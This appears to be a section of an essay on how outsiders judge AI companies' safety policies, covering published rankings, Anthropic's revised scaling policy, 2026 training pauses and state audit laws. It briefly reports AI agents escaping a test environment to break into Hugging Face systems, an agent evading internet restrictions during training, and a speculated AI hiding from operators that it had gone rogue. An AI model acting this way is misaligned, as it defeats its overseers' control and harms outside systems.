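A ranking on security alone would therefore look quite different. Amazon came second to last in all three rankings, but Gray thought its company-wide security was more impressive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. He didn't know whether this was true of its AI teams. The CFI reviewers also praised Amazon's protection of its data centres and called Microsoft's security excellent. For someone who mainly fears that a foreign state will steal a model, these judgements are more useful than the overall order.

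None of the rankings included Inflection. In his comments on the company, Gray added that a companion AI would do little to get humanity through the most dangerous period, so companies should probably build such systems much later. A LessWrong reader asked why an AI focused on psychology would be especially risky. Gray replied that it might become better at understanding what people think, and so better at hiding from its operators that it had gone rogue. Neither had evidence from an actual system, and the reader doubted Gray's claim because ordinary models have already been trained on an enormous number of books about people.

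### Answers too vague to compare

Soares published no criteria for his ranking and relied on a skim, so readers can't follow his reasoning for each company as they can with the CFI spreadsheet. Gray read the policies more carefully but thought that unless a company fought the government's premises or wrote something plainly foolish, "there isn't actually much to evaluate". For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000. Gray asked whether that difference mattered, and whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. He concluded that a proper assessment would have to look at the companies' track records and other statements.

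This also gives companies an incentive to be vague about their disagreements. Meta stated its disagreement openly and came last, while a company with the same doubts could have hidden them behind general language and given reviewers less to object to. The CFI method reduces this advantage by giving no points for a practice that a company clearly fails to address, but a vague answer can still earn a "maybe".

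Gray also had personal connections to the two companies he ranked highest. In his separate post on the RSP, he disclosed that a housemate and several friends worked at Anthropic, and that he and his spouse held OpenAI units, a financial stake in the company, though they were financially secure without them. Soares put the same two companies on top, so these connections may not have affected Gray's ranking, but the post with the rankings doesn't mention them. The CFI review also discloses nothing about its scorers' interests, and it names only nine of the fifteen.

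None of the companies appears to have replied publicly to Soares's post, so Gray's guesses about what Microsoft and Amazon really wanted remain one reader's impressions.

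## What do later assessments show about judging companies from outside?

The policies that Soares and Gray compared soon changed. OpenAI published its promised Preparedness Framework, but it dissolved the superalignment team, which it had set up in July 2023 and whose alignment plan Gray had admired. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the team ended with more than three years of its four-year plan left. Gray could not have predicted from OpenAI's answer to the UK how soon this would happen.

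Scaling policies spread to more companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the signers. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in the index twice a year.

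### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its RSP, which no longer commits the company to pause on its own whenever it can't meet its safety requirements. The strictest of the old requirements became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its own safety goals, along with Risk Reports that also cover models it uses only internally. It wants outsiders to review these reports.

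Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of RSPs and later joined Anthropic, led the revision. He thought the old policy had worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, it had led many departments to cooperate on making Claude resist jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years they might well have models at the next levels, whose weights they would need to protect from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, and he expected some rivals to treat such a pause as an opportunity.

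Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop, so they felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable calls, but he no longer expected tests to settle such questions. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

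Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change in advance, but he thought people had relied on the old commitment and that dropping it would make companies and governments trust each other less. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but said people should still hold the company accountable. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, but Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

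The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anyone scoring a voluntary policy is therefore scoring rules that the company can rewrite when they become burdensome. Karnofsky's defence strengthens Soares's case for not relying on such rules. Karnofsky didn't believe that a policy like this would make any leading company slow down much on its own, and he agreed that society can't leave the problem to the companies.

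### Two ways of keeping score

Later assessors tried to judge more than the companies' policies. Wang and colleagues checked what companies had done to meet the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices in general.

| | White House study | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
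|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 9 |
| Standard | 8 commitments, split into 30 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators in 6 areas, weighted as each reviewer sees fit |
| Evidence | What companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024 | Public documents, news reports, test results and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
| Scorers | Two of the researchers, working separately, then the whole team where they disagreed | Seven outside experts, whose individual grades are confidential |
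| Highest | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C |
| Lowest | Apple 13% | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all F |

Both assessments have the same top three companies, and their rankings are close to those from 2023. The index ranks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order as Soares did. The White House study's order matches Gray's, except that Amazon and Meta tie. So a skim and a careful reading by two people at or close to MIRI produced roughly the same order as much more laborious methods. This is mildly reassuring about the 2023 rankings, though all these assessors tend to favour companies that publish a lot about safety.

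Whether OpenAI or Anthropic ranks first depends on which indicators an assessor counts. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 White House indicators and Anthropic met 24. Three of the 30 concern "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and early cancer detection, along with education about AI. OpenAI met two of these and Anthropic met none. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes would have good reason to leave these three out, and without them Anthropic leads by 24 to 23.

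### Promises without evidence

Wang and colleagues could identify promises that companies had shown no public sign of keeping, which someone reading only the policies can't do. The average company met only 53% of the indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The researchers also rejected some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for paying people who report security flaws, but it hadn't said whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

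The worst results were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, so a zero doesn't mean that its security is bad. High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarks and similar labels was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models, so they got the points without doing anything. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

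Because the researchers published all 480 scores, readers can find mistakes in them. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers give zero in the text but full marks in the table. Those marks would also raise Palantir's total from 37% to 47%. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their yes-or-no judgements, mostly because the commitments were so vague.

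The study's biggest limitation is that it used only what companies had published about themselves. A company could lose points for not disclosing information, but misconduct revealed by leaks, lawsuits or journalism could not lower its score.

### What a panel can add

The Future of Life Institute did use such evidence. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. They also considered lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots, and how models perform on safety tests. Companies also disclosed facts in the survey that they hadn't put in their policies. OpenAI, for example, said its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. The institute keeps most of its indicators the same from one edition to the next, so it can also notice when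 a company retreats from a promise.

Its lowest grades were for existential safety, meaning how well companies are prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which scored higher mainly for their research and support for outside researchers. The panel therefore came close to Soares's 2023 verdict on the danger that concerned him most, although its overall grades were more favorable.

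The institute acknowledges that it must take official company reports as true. It can't judge how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely disclose enough. It may also undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, including xAI, which had always answered before.

The grades also depend on the choice of graders and indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised. Someone who disagrees with the panel can't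 recalculate its grades with different weightings, though they can do so with the White House scores.

Neither assessment appears to derive from Soares's post. Wang and colleagues cite the CFI review but not Soares in their review of earlier work, and the institute's list of related projects includes neither.

### Did the policies predict the pauses of 2026?

Soares had argued that what companies do matters more than what they write to governments. Two events in the autumn of 2026 tested this claim. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model.

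Readers of OpenAI's framework had some warning of an earlier slowdown. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned about a July incident in which AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also cited early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach Critical, the framework's highest level, for cyberattacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

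A careful reader of the framework could have expected this kind of response. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold. The reader couldn't be sure the rule would still mean the same thing by the time a model triggered it.

The September pause is harder to trace to a written rule. It began after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 28 September, with the pause still on, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of every such training run before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule, so the pause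 came before the policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted this. The delay would have surprised anyone who relied on Anthropic's RSP, since the company had dropped its commitment to pause only nine months earlier. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was a much better guide, since he wrote there that recent progress had convinced him that companies must slow down. Gray had suggested in 2023 that assessors look at companies' other statements and track records, and doing so would have helped in this case.

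These events support Soares's claim, but they also show how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's conduct. Almost everything the public knows about either pause comes from the company concerned. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause, but neither reader could check.

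People also disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One of them, Lifland (2026), argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Soares wanted an indefinite pause, but Amodei still considers a full halt neither feasible nor desirable.

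### From scorecards to audits

Governments have begun to require some outside checking. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

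An auditor with legal access could answer questions that no assessor has been able to answer so far, such as whether a company really limits who can reach its weights. But auditors normally check whether a company follows a set of rules, and if those rules are the company's own, a lax company can pass easily. A developer that promises very little and keeps its word would get a better audit than one that promises to stop at the first sign of danger and breaks that promise once, though the first may well be more dangerous. Soares instead proposed that actuaries estimate the danger itself, whatever the company had promised. Such an estimate would be more useful than an audit, but it would require judging the probability of human extinction, which an audit does not.

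In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. He also wants evaluators to work inside companies with employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would be well placed to tell whether a pause was real, but for now their access depends on Anthropic's permission.

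Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, but thought liability would not be enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Companies would pay Soares's premium in advance, whereas a court can make them pay only after the harm.

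### Who can afford to criticise?

In 2024 Akash Wasil argued that too few people evaluate AI companies' plans, because good criticism benefits everyone but hurts the critics. Many people in AI safety hope to work for one of these companies, and they reasonably expect that a reputation for criticising them would ruin their chances. He added that the companies and Open Philanthropy, a large funder he thought was seen as sympathetic to them, controlled much of the money in the field. He also thought that people in these circles often dismissed harsh critics as unserious. He thanked MIRI and Bensinger, among others, for speaking up anyway.

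Wasil was reporting his impressions, and the person behind AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, had a different experience. He said senior people in the field had responded very positively to the site, though any who disliked it might not have told him. He also preferred to call the work "evaluation", because assessors should notice what companies do well. Wasil replied that people are more receptive to detailed scores than to arguments that the whole approach is wrong. If so, someone who wants to stay on good terms with the companies will find it easier to write a scorecard than a post like Soares's.

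The assessors in this section mostly worked at universities and nonprofits, which fits Wasil's account but doesn't prove it. The Future of Life Institute chose panel members without conflicts of interest, and people without such conflicts are less likely to know what happens inside a company. People with better access often depend on the company. The institute's reviewers thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their outside testers less independent by paying them. The audits in Illinois could have the same weakness if developers choose and pay their own auditors.
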